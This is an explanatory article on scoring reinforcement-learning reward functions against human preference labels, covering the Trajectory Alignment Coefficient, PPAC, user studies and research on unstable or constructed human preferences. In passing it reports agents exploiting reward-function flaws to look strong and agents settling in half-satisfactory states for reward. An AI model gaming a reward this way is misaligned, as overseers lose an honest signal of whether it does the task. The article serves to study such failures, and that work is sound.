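# Choosing a reward function on unreliable human preferences

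## What does it mean to score a reward function against human preferences?

Reinforcement learning trains software to act. The software, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, the training algorithm shifts the agent's behaviour towards actions that increase the total reward. A person has to write the reward function, which is the rule that sets these numbers. For chess, the reward can simply be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Driving a car or running an industrial plant has no such simple rule, so a person has to express in numbers what it means to do the task well.

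A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as a single drive from the garage to the office. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Later rewards usually count for less, because the designer picks a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γ to the power t. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which training produces. The stakeholder is the person whose goals the reward function should express, often an expert in the task who has never written a reward function. The designer is the practitioner who writes or selects one for the stakeholder.

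*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how well a reward function matches a stakeholder's preferences. The stakeholder compares examples of behaviour, and the designer counts how often the reward function puts them in the same order as the stakeholder did. The resulting score is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which first appeared in a shorter workshop paper, *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*.

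### Why reading a reward function is not enough

In a university lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes a reward function for driving that gives +1 for each stretch of road covered and −1 for a crash. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes gets +3, while a car that never leaves its parking space gets 0. The function therefore scores crashing above staying parked, even though both reward values look sensible.

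Published work contains the same mistake. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and reconstructed the reward functions of ten in detail. Nine of the ten could be used to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

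Changing a single number can spoil a reward function. Hungry-Thirsty is a toy world of four by four squares with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its task is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. When Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on (−5, 0, 3.25, 5), the agents were not hungry for about 32 steps out of 200, on average across several algorithms and settings. With (−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5), the average was about one step. Presumably the extra 1.5 gave agents enough reward in a half-satisfactory state that they stayed there. One practitioner who had to choose between such functions found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the outcome.

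Part of the difficulty is that a reward function scores single steps, while the stakeholder cares about whole courses of behaviour, and the total reward depends on how long each condition lasts. Knox and colleagues add that driving well involves progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear and passenger comfort, which the designer has to weigh on a single scale. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would not all choose the same weights.

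Most designers therefore train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. This is slow, and the designer may end up fitting the reward function to one learning algorithm. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, that unstable training can make a good reward function look poor, and that an agent can make a poor reward function look strong by exploiting a flaw in it. A check that needs no training avoids both problems.

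### How rewards put behaviour in order

A reward function can be checked against human preferences because, together with a discount factor, it ranks behaviour before any agent is trained. For two trajectories A and B that begin in the same state, A ranks at least as high as B exactly when A's return is at least as large as B's.

Roads are unpredictable and many policies act partly at random, so a policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories. To rank two such distributions, one compares their expected returns, meaning the average return with each trajectory weighted by its probability. Muslimani and colleagues require the two distributions to have the same starting conditions, for a reason explained below in the discussion of reward shaping.

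Their example is a car with three possible trajectories. A successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. They add a gamble, a distribution that gives success with probability 90% and a crash with probability 10%. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The reward function therefore produces this order, from best to worst:

success (10), gamble (4), parked (0), crash (−50).

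A person would probably rather leave the car parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. Her ranking, from best to worst, is success, parked, gamble, crash.

The reward function ranks the three plain outcomes as the person does and differs only when the gamble is included, so the comparison should include probability distributions over outcomes. Driving has a higher expected return than parking until the chance of a crash reaches one in six, even though the values 10, 0 and −50 seem to penalize crashes heavily. Knox and colleagues calculated the corresponding break-even points for the nine published driving rewards. Even the most cautious of these would favor driving with a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17.

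### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

To compute TAC, the designer collects pairs of trajectories, or of distributions over trajectories. For each pair the stakeholder records a preference label: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. The designer then works out which member of the pair has the higher expected return under the reward function. Every pair now has two verdicts, and TAC measures how well they agree, using Kendall's tau-b, a statistic from 1945 for comparing rankings that contain ties:

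TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

- P is the number of concordant pairs, where the label and the reward function give the same order.
- Q is the number of discordant pairs, where they give opposite orders.
- X₀ is the number of pairs that tie under the reward function only.
- Y₀ is the number of pairs that tie in the labels only.

A score of 1 means that the reward function reproduces every label, and −1 means that it reverses every one.

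The four items in the driving example make six pairs. Five are concordant, and the sixth, the gamble against staying parked, is discordant. There are no ties, so the formula reduces to (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The reward function and the human preferences agree on 83% of the pairs. Without ties, a score of 0 means agreement on half the pairs.

A tie also lowers the score, but by less than a reversed pair does. Suppose the designer makes the crash worth −90 instead of −50. The gamble now has an expected return of 0 and ties with staying parked, while the person still ranks parking higher. P is 5, Q is 0 and X₀ is 1, so the score is 5 / √(6 × 5), or about 0.91. Any value below −90 puts all six pairs in the person's order and raises the score to 1.

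This count weights every pair equally. The discordant pair in the example concerns the risk of a crash, yet it lowers the score as much as a disagreement over two nearly identical ways of parking would. Knox and colleagues noted this limitation in their own comparison of orderings, where a mismatch reveals a flaw but not its severity, unless the person's preference is known to be strong.

The score also depends on which pairs the stakeholder sees. She does not have to compare every pair, but if all the trajectories come from one part of the task, a flaw elsewhere will go undetected. Muslimani and colleagues advise using a mixture of qualitatively different behaviours, which they obtained from partly trained agents. In Hungry-Thirsty, they computed TAC for 54 reward functions on small sets of trajectories and compared them with the scores from a set of 1,200. With 12 trajectories the correlation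 averaged 0.83, and with 100 it was 0.98.

A TAC computed from only a few pairs is a rough estimate, even if every label is correct. A complete ranking of twelve trajectories gives 66 pairs, and a harder task may need more. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested, in a car-racing game, whether a reward function's TAC predicted which trained agents the source of the preferences would favour. It did so reliably only above a certain number of preferences. The paper's main experiments collected ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few for the score to help much.

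### Why harmless changes to the reward leave the score alone

Designers often add hints to a reward function to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed. Careless hints change the task, as when a bonus for staying in the middle of the lane discourages a driver from swerving around a pedestrian. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the task. The designer picks a function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to every state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from a state s to a state s′.

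These additions cancel along a trajectory, except at the starting state s₀. The potential of each later state is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. The starting state's potential is only subtracted, so the whole return changes by −Φ(s₀). If two trajectories start in the same state, both returns change by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. TAC depends only on that order, so it doesn't change either.

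The argument fails when the behaviours have different starting conditions, and Muslimani and colleagues prove that some choice of Φ will then reverse their order. A designer who wants a stable score should therefore compare only behaviours with the same starting conditions.

Their proofs cover tasks that never end. In such tasks, multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant also leaves the score unchanged. Knox warns that in tasks that do end, adding a constant can change which policy is best. For example, if the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 to every step makes it +1, so the agent earns more by delaying than by finishing quickly.

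### Other ways to measure a reward function

Earlier measures compared one reward function with another. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC. It first converts both functions to a standard form, which removes potential-based shaping, and then correlates the two sets of rewards, which removes differences of scale. The distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in unfamiliar environments. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) identified a weakness in EPIC's conversion step, which evaluates a learned reward function in situations outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. The paper's alternative uses only transitions that can occur in the environment.

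Both methods give fine-grained answers, but they need the true reward function as a reference, and a designer who had it could simply use it. In laboratory work, where the true reward is known, TAC can also be used to compare a learned reward with it, because orderings from any source can replace the human labels in the formula. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) used TAC to compare the orderings under a learned reward with those under a known true one, on trajectories with a common start.

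In 2024, W. Bradley Knox and James MacGlashan, whose work is the source of the driving example, took human preferences as the reference. Their check tests whether the person's order matches the order by expected return. Because the result is only yes or no, it gives little guidance to a designer who has to improve a flawed reward function or choose between two that both fail. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, chose TAC to help designers tune reward weights because it needs no true reward and gives a graded answer.

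Wang and colleagues argue that TAC is too coarse because comparisons of pairs cannot separate an excellent reward function from a moderately good one. They propose the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) instead. It starts from pairs of trajectories in which one is preferred and the other rejected. The method treats all the preferred trajectories as coming from an expert whose policy is optimal under the unknown true reward, and all the rejected ones as coming from a weaker policy. It imitates the weaker policy and then improves the imitation step by step towards the expert, which produces a series of policies ranked from worse to better. A candidate reward function also ranks these policies, by expected return, and PPAC is the average rank correlation between the two rankings.

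They tested five reward functions on DoorKey, a grid puzzle in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

| Reward function | TAC, DoorKey | PPAC, DoorKey | TAC, HalfCheetah | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential-based shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
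| Large bonus for the second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) reward | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

TAC gave a perfect score of 1 to a reward function with a large bonus for the wrong goal. This is a serious failure, although the choice of pairs explains much of it. All the trajectories came from two policies, one fully trained and one half-trained on the true reward. Any reward function that rated the first above the second scored 1. Neither policy had learned to pursue the wrong goal, so the pairs were unlikely to reveal the bonus. A more varied set might have revealed it, but a designer seldom knows in advance which flaw to sample for, so the criticism still partly holds.

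PPAC's finer scale requires a stronger assumption about the labels. If the stakeholder prefers the wrong trajectories, the method will treat them as expert behaviour, and its scale will rise towards the wrong behaviour. Wang and colleagues also caution that a high PPAC validates a reward function only within the range of behaviour that the trajectories cover.

### The score and the stakeholder's real preferences

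TAC compares a reward function with preference labels, but the designer wants to know whether the reward function is misaligned, meaning that it orders behaviours differently from the stakeholder's true, informed preferences. TAC measures this as long as the labels are correct. If some are wrong, a misaligned reward function can score 1, and an aligned one can score lower for each label it rightly contradicts.

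Label errors can be random or systematic. A random label error happens by chance, independently of the other labels, as when a tired expert presses the wrong key. A systematic label error points in the same direction whenever a certain kind of comparison comes up. The error rate on a given pair is the probability that its label is the reverse of the true preference. P, Q, X₀ and Y₀ count matches and ties with the labels the stakeholder recorded, so they don't show either kind of error or its rate.

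Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge the danger in their Broader Impact Statement. They write that if a stakeholder's preferences "do not accurately reflect their true beliefs", the metric's output may be unreliable and could mislead reward design.

The designer may be misled even when she picks the better of two candidates. A score of 0.9 against 0.6 looks decisive, and practitioners in the paper's user study found choosing easier when they had such numbers. Overconfident selection means choosing a reward function with more confidence than the quality of the preference labels justifies. A designer does this if she treats 0.9 against 0.6 as settling the matter without knowing how many of the labels are wrong or in which direction.

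## Has the score been tested with preferences that were wrong?

No user study has tested the score with wrong preferences. Muslimani and colleagues published user studies of TAC in 2025 and 2026 to find out whether the score helps practitioners choose or tune a reward function. In the 2025 study, a formula produced the preferences, so all of them were correct. In the 2026 study, an author of the paper labelled the pairs, and nobody measured or varied how accurate the labels were. The results show what designers gain from the score when its labels are good, but there is only indirect evidence about what they would do with a score based on bad labels.

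### Reward design without a score

TAC was meant to improve on designing reward functions by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. They then looked for the consequences of this method in Hungry-Thirsty, the grid with food and water in the corners.

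One consequence is overfitting, where a reward function beats a rival under the learning algorithm and settings the designer happened to use, but loses to it across a wider range of them. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents avoided hunger. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07). They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions that human experts had written. Five of the six pairwise correlations lay between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth was 0.25. With the function (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1), agents avoided hunger for about 28 steps per episode under one algorithm and about 3 under another.

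The researchers also gave 30 experts, most of them graduate students, an hour to pick a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. More than half (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to express the task in at least some layouts of the grid. When food and water were close together, 83% of the submissions worked, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Of 22 experts who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had also tried one that did clearly better under at least one of three standard algorithms. "Clearly better" meant a margin of 20,000 steps over 5,000 training episodes, or four steps per episode. That margin is small, so the result suggests that overfitting is common but doesn't show how much it hurts performance.

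Most of the experts (83%) had judged how good each of the four states was in itself. One of them reasoned that quenching thirst is better than satisfying hunger and wrote the reward function (−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1). An agent with this function collects 0.3 for every step it spends hungry but not thirsty, so its best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Only 30% of the experts mentioned how rewards add up over time.

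TAC addresses this mistake directly because it compares the total rewards of whole trajectories. But it doesn't measure how easily an agent will learn from the reward function, because it doesn't need a trained agent.

### Choosing between two reward functions

In the Hungry-Thirsty study, Muslimani and colleagues told 11 practitioners that they would work with a domain expert. The participants learned the rules of the game, and most also played it. They then watched clips of 12 trajectories alongside the expert's ranking. Their task was to pick the reward function in each pair that better reflected the expert's preferences.

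Each participant did this for four rounds in each of three conditions. In one condition they saw only the reward functions, in another they also saw each function's TAC, and in the last they saw the TAC and a plot that showed the expert's ranking beside the reward function's.

When participants saw only the reward functions, they chose the better one 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with TAC and 95% with both TAC and the plot. Their reported workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with TAC and 1.83 with both. All these improvements were statistically significant. Some participants gained more than others, because without TAC six of the eleven did no better than chance and three made no mistakes.

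The researchers generated the domain expert's ranking of the 12 trajectories by counting the steps on which the agent was not hungry, instead of asking a person. They used the same count to decide which reward function in a pair was better, so the ranking was correct by construction. Participants could therefore do well by trusting the score without question, and the results can't distinguish those who understood the reward functions from those who just followed the score.

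The choices were also easy for a good score to get right. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function avoided hunger for only one or two steps out of 200, compared with 30 to 52 for the better function. The remaining pair was close, at 39 against 31. The study is good evidence that TAC helps people spot a reward function that fails almost completely, but weak evidence that it helps them choose between two plausible candidates.

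The researchers used a questionnaire to ask participants how confident they were in their selections. This might have revealed overconfidence, but only if some scores had been misleading. Judging by the paper's supplement, they also asked most participants whether they trusted the expert and the information they received, but the paper reports no answers.

The plot had only a small effect on success, but it could help a designer find wrong labels. If the expert placed a clip near the bottom and the reward function places it near the top, the designer can watch the clip to check which placement is right. Eight of the eleven participants liked the version with the plot best, and one praised it for showing which trajectories were aligned and which were not. The ranking contained no wrong labels, so the study could not test whether participants would have caught one.

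The sample of 12 trajectories may also be too small. The correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200 trajectories, mentioned earlier, is an average over 50 random draws of 12, and Muslimani and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.11. With 25 trajectories, the average was 0.93.

The correlation is again Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, 0.83 means that about one in twelve pairs of reward functions have a different order under the small set than under the large one. All of this disagreement comes from sampling, because the preferences again came from the hunger count. A real stakeholder's mistakes would add to it.

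### Tuning eight weights

Choosing between two finished reward functions is simpler than writing one, so Muslimani and colleagues moved to a harder task in 2026. Eleven practitioners, all with advanced degrees, had to tune the weights of a reward function to fit an expert's preferences. The function was for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags, and it had eight weights for things such as distance to the pad, tilt, engine use, crashing and landing safely.

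The expert this time was one of the authors, who watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better clip in each without seeing rewards or other measurements. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and, after every change to the weights, the return of each trajectory in them. Six participants also saw the TAC, and the other five were the control group. Control participants could still check pair by pair whether their reward functions agreed with the expert, so the experiment isolates the effect of adding one summary number.

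The researchers trained agents on each final reward function and recorded how often the lander came down with at least one leg on the pad. The success rate averaged 0.20 in the control group and 0.63 in the TAC group. Participants had adjusted their weights about 50 times without TAC and 44 times with it. Reported workload was lower with TAC, at 2.81 compared with 4.07.

The paper reports a p-value of 0.042 for the difference in landing success, using a one-sided test that looks only for an advantage for TAC. A two-sided test on the same data gives about 0.083. The control group's average comes entirely from one person, whose agents landed on the pad 99% of the time, while those of the other four never did. If one more control participant had done as well, the one-sided p-value would have been about 0.13. The TAC group also rated its experience in reward design a little higher, at 5.8 against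 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Eleven people are too few to establish the benefit, though it may well be real.

The individual results are more informative than the averages:

| Group | Final TAC | Landing success | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TAC | 0.81 | 0.99 | 89 |
| With TAC | 0.76 | 1.00 | 80 |
| With TAC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 19 |
| With TAC | 0.73 | 0.17 | 55 |
| Control | 0.68 | 0.00 | 8 |
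| Control | 0.64 | 0.99 | 86 |
| With TAC | 0.62 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Control | 0.61 | 0.00 | 21 |
| With TAC | 0.42 | 0.00 | 16 |
| Control | 0.41 | 0.00 | 54 |
| Control | 0.24 | 0.00 | 79 |

The three reward functions that scored below 0.5 all failed, and the two with the highest scores almost always succeeded. Between 0.6 and 0.75, the score predicted success poorly. Agents trained with a function that scored 0.62 landed every time, while those trained with one that scored 0.68 never did.

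This can be explained without wrong labels. The expert's preferences covered more than reaching the pad. For instance, when both clips showed a failure, the expert preferred a quick crash to a long hover that wasted fuel before an inevitable crash. A reward function can match many labels of this kind without teaching an agent to land. The participant with a TAC of 0.73 had set every weight to zero except a large reward for a safe landing. Such a function ranks a safe landing above a crash, but it gives an agent that has never landed no information about what to try next. This probably explains the success rate of 17%.

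Some of the 148 labels may still have been wrong, and because only one person labelled them, there are no second labels from which to estimate an error rate. After so many adjustments, the final scores may also partly reflect luck, a problem discussed below with the effects of label errors. The same paper does consider wrong labels when it trains reward functions to maximise a smoothed version of TAC, but no designer has to decide there whether to believe the score.

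### Would a designer notice a misleading score?

The Hungry-Thirsty participants behaved as if they relied heavily on the TAC score. With it, they made far better choices and took about half as long, although the difference in time was not statistically significant. If they had followed a misleading score just as closely, they would have done worse than with no score. But they knew the rules and could watch the clips, so they might have noticed if the expert had ranked hungry agents above well-fed ones. A designer who works with a real specialist often lacks that knowledge, which is why she asked for the preferences.

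The nearest evidence comes from research on other tools. *Interpreting Interpretability* observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 about software that explains the predictions of machine-learning models. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the visualisations showed. Kaur et al. (2024) summarise several such studies and add that lay users have the same trouble, and that people misjudge data and models even when they have the extra information. These findings make it less likely that a plot beside the TAC would be enough to expose bad labels, although a ranking of 12 video clips is easier to check than an explanation of a statistical model.

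*AutoDS* (2021), a study of software that automates data science, offers a closer parallel. In its comparison group, which built models by hand, some participants forgot to set test data aside. They measured accuracy on their training data and so reported very high but incorrect scores. They acknowledged the mistake in interviews afterwards. Here too, a suitable measure was computed from the wrong data, and these participants submitted their models without checking the surprisingly good results. This was a side observation, and the study did not set out to measure how often people miss such errors.

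*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites a study by Bussone and colleagues in which users of clinical decision-support systems tended to rely too much on the system's recommendation over their own expertise. A designer with a TAC score has even less knowledge of her own to check it against, because the preferences belong to someone else. She can train an agent in simulation and watch what it does before anyone uses it, a safeguard that clinics often lack. But she will recognise only the failures that someone without the stakeholder's knowledge can see.

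The stakeholder could supply that knowledge if she looked at the score. *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022) reports interviews with data scientists and with experts in the subjects being modelled. The median data scientist mentioned performance metrics 11 times and the median subject expert 3.5 times, and the experts were unsure how error metrics related to their goals. If reward design follows the same pattern, the stakeholder who could recognise a wrong label pays little attention to the score, leaving it to someone who can't tell that the label is wrong.

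None of this work concerned reward functions or measured how people's choices change as the labels behind a score get worse. It suggests that people are likely to over-rely on TAC, but doesn't show how common this would be. A small change to the Hungry-Thirsty study could test this. The researchers could reverse the expert's order for one kind of comparison, keep everything else the same, and measure how often participants still chose the function with the higher score and how confident they were in that choice.

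## When does a recorded preference reflect no settled view?

The test suggested above would reverse an expert's preference order for one kind of comparison, so it assumes that she has one. Someone who has to label a pair of behaviours will usually give an answer whether or not she had an opinion beforehand, and the label looks the same either way.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that recorded preferences often reflect no settled view in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. In RLHF, people compare or score a model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then trains to earn high predicted scores. The reward model is a reward function learned from preference labels, so, like TAC, it depends on the quality of those labels. Their argument draws on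 sixty years of research into how people answer questions.

### Answers without an opinion

In a study published in 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had tossed a coin. If nobody changed their mind and everyone without an opinion guessed, only about six of the twenty had an opinion. Those six would repeat their answer, and about seven of the other fourteen would do so by chance.

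Converse found that answers from the first and second interviews predicted answers in the third equally well. Some people may have changed their minds, but if opinions had drifted gradually, the second interview would have been the better predictor. The result fits a population in which some people have fixed views and the rest answer at random. On one question, about the role of government in housing and electric power, this model fitted almost perfectly, and fewer than one American in five belonged to the group with fixed views. Badly worded questions could also produce unstable answers, but people who had brought up a subject themselves answered questions about it much more consistently, so the wording can't have been the whole problem.

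A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A non-attitude isn't a label error in the usual sense, because there is no true preference for the label to reverse. It still affects TAC, because a reward function's score depends on whether it agrees with the recorded answer.

### Preferences that depend on the question

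People can also have real reasons for an answer and still give a different one when the question changes form. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed this with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values were almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

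In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

Random errors can't explain these results. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each student had one true preference but sometimes made random errors when choosing between the bets or pricing them. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet. To fit the data from the first experiment, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can never exceed 0.25. The reversals also occurred when 14 students played for real money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports them among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

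The answers probably differ because the two tasks direct attention to different things. People who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds, but when they choose between two bets they have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. When the experimenter pointed out the inconsistency to 11 of the students who had played for money, nine changed at least one answer, and two insisted that all their answers reflected their true feelings.

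A stakeholder who scores each drive out of 100 may rank the drives differently when she compares them in pairs. A designer can compute TAC from either ranking, and neither is obviously the true one. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) asks in what sense preferences exist if different ways of asking produce different rankings. He thinks people often construct a preference while they answer instead of reporting one they already had.

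Wording alone can change which option people prefer, which is called a framing effect. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease that threatens 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other was a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. These students read the outcomes as lives saved, and 72% chose the certain option. Most of a second group, who read the same outcomes as deaths, chose the gamble. The driving example in the first section contains a similar gamble, and a stakeholder might judge it differently if she hears that the car "arrives safely nine times in ten" than if she hears that it "crashes one time in ten".

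A constructed preference may not last long. Simon (2008) measured how preferences shifted as people made a decision. The shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

People do have some settled preferences. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a marketing research paper, argues that inherent preferences are common and important, and that work on constructed preferences has moved too far from the older view. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that most people can reliably tell a clearly good answer from a clearly bad one, but they expect judgements to be less reliable when they involve values or unfamiliar questions.

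This suggests that a driving expert's label will reflect a settled view when she compares a safe arrival with a crash. Her choice between two mediocre drives, one jerky and one slow, is more likely to depend on what she happens to notice. The label doesn't show whether the Lunar Lander expert who preferred a quick crash to a long, wasteful hover had held that view for years or formed it while watching the clips.

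### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four categories. They recommend discarding or down-weighting non-attitudes, treating constructed preferences with caution and asking better questions, repairing the task when it produces measurement artifacts, and training on genuine preferences. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and under different wordings, and they help predict what a person will do.

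The researchers applied these categories to PRISM, a dataset in which people talk to language models and score the answers. They found 44 cases in which a person scored the same answer twice, from the same model and in reply to the same message, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

| Category | What the scores reflect | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions | 25 (57%) |
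| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or carelessness in the rating task | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine preference | A real view that is not yet firm | A reply that agreed with a statement about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

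The percentages describe only the 44 contradictions, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. A stable genuine preference could not appear among these contradictions.

The researchers also had to infer what each rater was thinking. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, and they classed all 18 contradictions on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They present the close match between type of content and category as support for their scheme, but they had already used the type of content to assign the categories. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

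Some of these contradictions may have ordinary causes. PRISM participants rated answers within whole conversations, so two identical exchanges could have followed different earlier ones. One person rated the same acknowledgement of thanks 100 on one occasion and 50 on another, perhaps because she was reacting to the advice that came before it.

Inattention is another possible cause. Someone who rates dozens of answers may barely look at a greeting before moving the slider. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. Inattention therefore probably doesn't explain all of them, though a person can pass an attention check and still skim a greeting. The distinction matters to a designer because a rest or clearer instructions can help a stakeholder who is inattentive, but not one who has no opinion.

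Answers that vary can also express a weak preference. If a person chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, A has a real advantage, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that it can be reasonable to train on such choices. But a designer who collects one label per pair can't tell a 75% preference from one that holds in every context. She also can't tell whether the variation comes from legitimate considerations or from something irrelevant, such as the order of the clips.

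### How often people contradict themselves

The researchers estimated how common contradictions are by searching two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a language model from 0 to 100. Scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

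Neither percentage is a reliable estimate. For PRISM, applying the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs gives a rate of 54.9%, according to an appendix to the paper. The median rate per person was 56.4%. Both rates are far above 19.9%.

The PluriHarms figure, by contrast, is probably too high. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged one request to be more harmful than the other. In 106 comparisons, people rated the request that the appendix classifies as more harmful over 15 points higher. These comparisons make up about 44% of the 240 supposed inconsistencies, although the researchers expected people to make these distinctions.

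In the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%. One pair contained two wordings of a question about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average ratings were 80 and 65, and one person gave 100 to one version and 0 to the other. The wording pushed ratings in one direction, which resembles systematic label error. Another pair was about how to find weaknesses in an app. For this pair, 22% of people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49, so the differences almost cancelled out.

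### Do the contradictions cancel out?

The ratings of the app requests suggest that such errors sometimes average out in a large dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they do not in PluriHarms as a whole, because less consistent annotators also give lower harm ratings. The less consistent half of the annotators scored requests 13.2 points lower, on average, than the other half.

The researchers then simulated a small labelling project. For each request, they repeatedly drew five people and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line. They report that filtering out the less consistent people reversed the verdict for 18.6% of requests. If more consistent people really are more lenient, collecting more ratings from the same mix of people will make the average more precise but won't remove the effect.

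However, this analysis measures consistency by sorting the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and comparing how much a person's ratings vary within a theme with how much they vary across random selections of requests that the same person rated. It doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same request, and requests on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose one person rates every privacy request at about 95, while another gives 20 to a harmless one and 90 to a dangerous one. The second person will tend to look less consistent and will also have a lower average, even if her ratings are more accurate. The link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore come partly from how the researchers measured inconsistency.

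According to the appendix, verdicts flipped for 17 requests when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the headline figure of 18.6% counts both sets of flips, filtering out the less consistent people changed only about 11% of verdicts. Some of those flips would probably have occurred with any random half of the annotators, because a vote among five people is unstable when opinion is divided.

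Repeating questions can reveal unstable answers, but even a better measure of consistency would not show which stable answers are correct. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be perfectly consistent while answering different questions. A person can also be consistently mistaken about the facts, which is the subject of the next section.

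Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare reward models trained on filtered and unfiltered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one. They doubt that a more elaborate statistical model of rating errors would solve the problem, because it could treat an absent opinion as a noisy version of a real one. They show that some people give very different scores to the same content and that wording can shift ratings, but they haven't yet shown how much this harms the finished system.

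### When neither option is better

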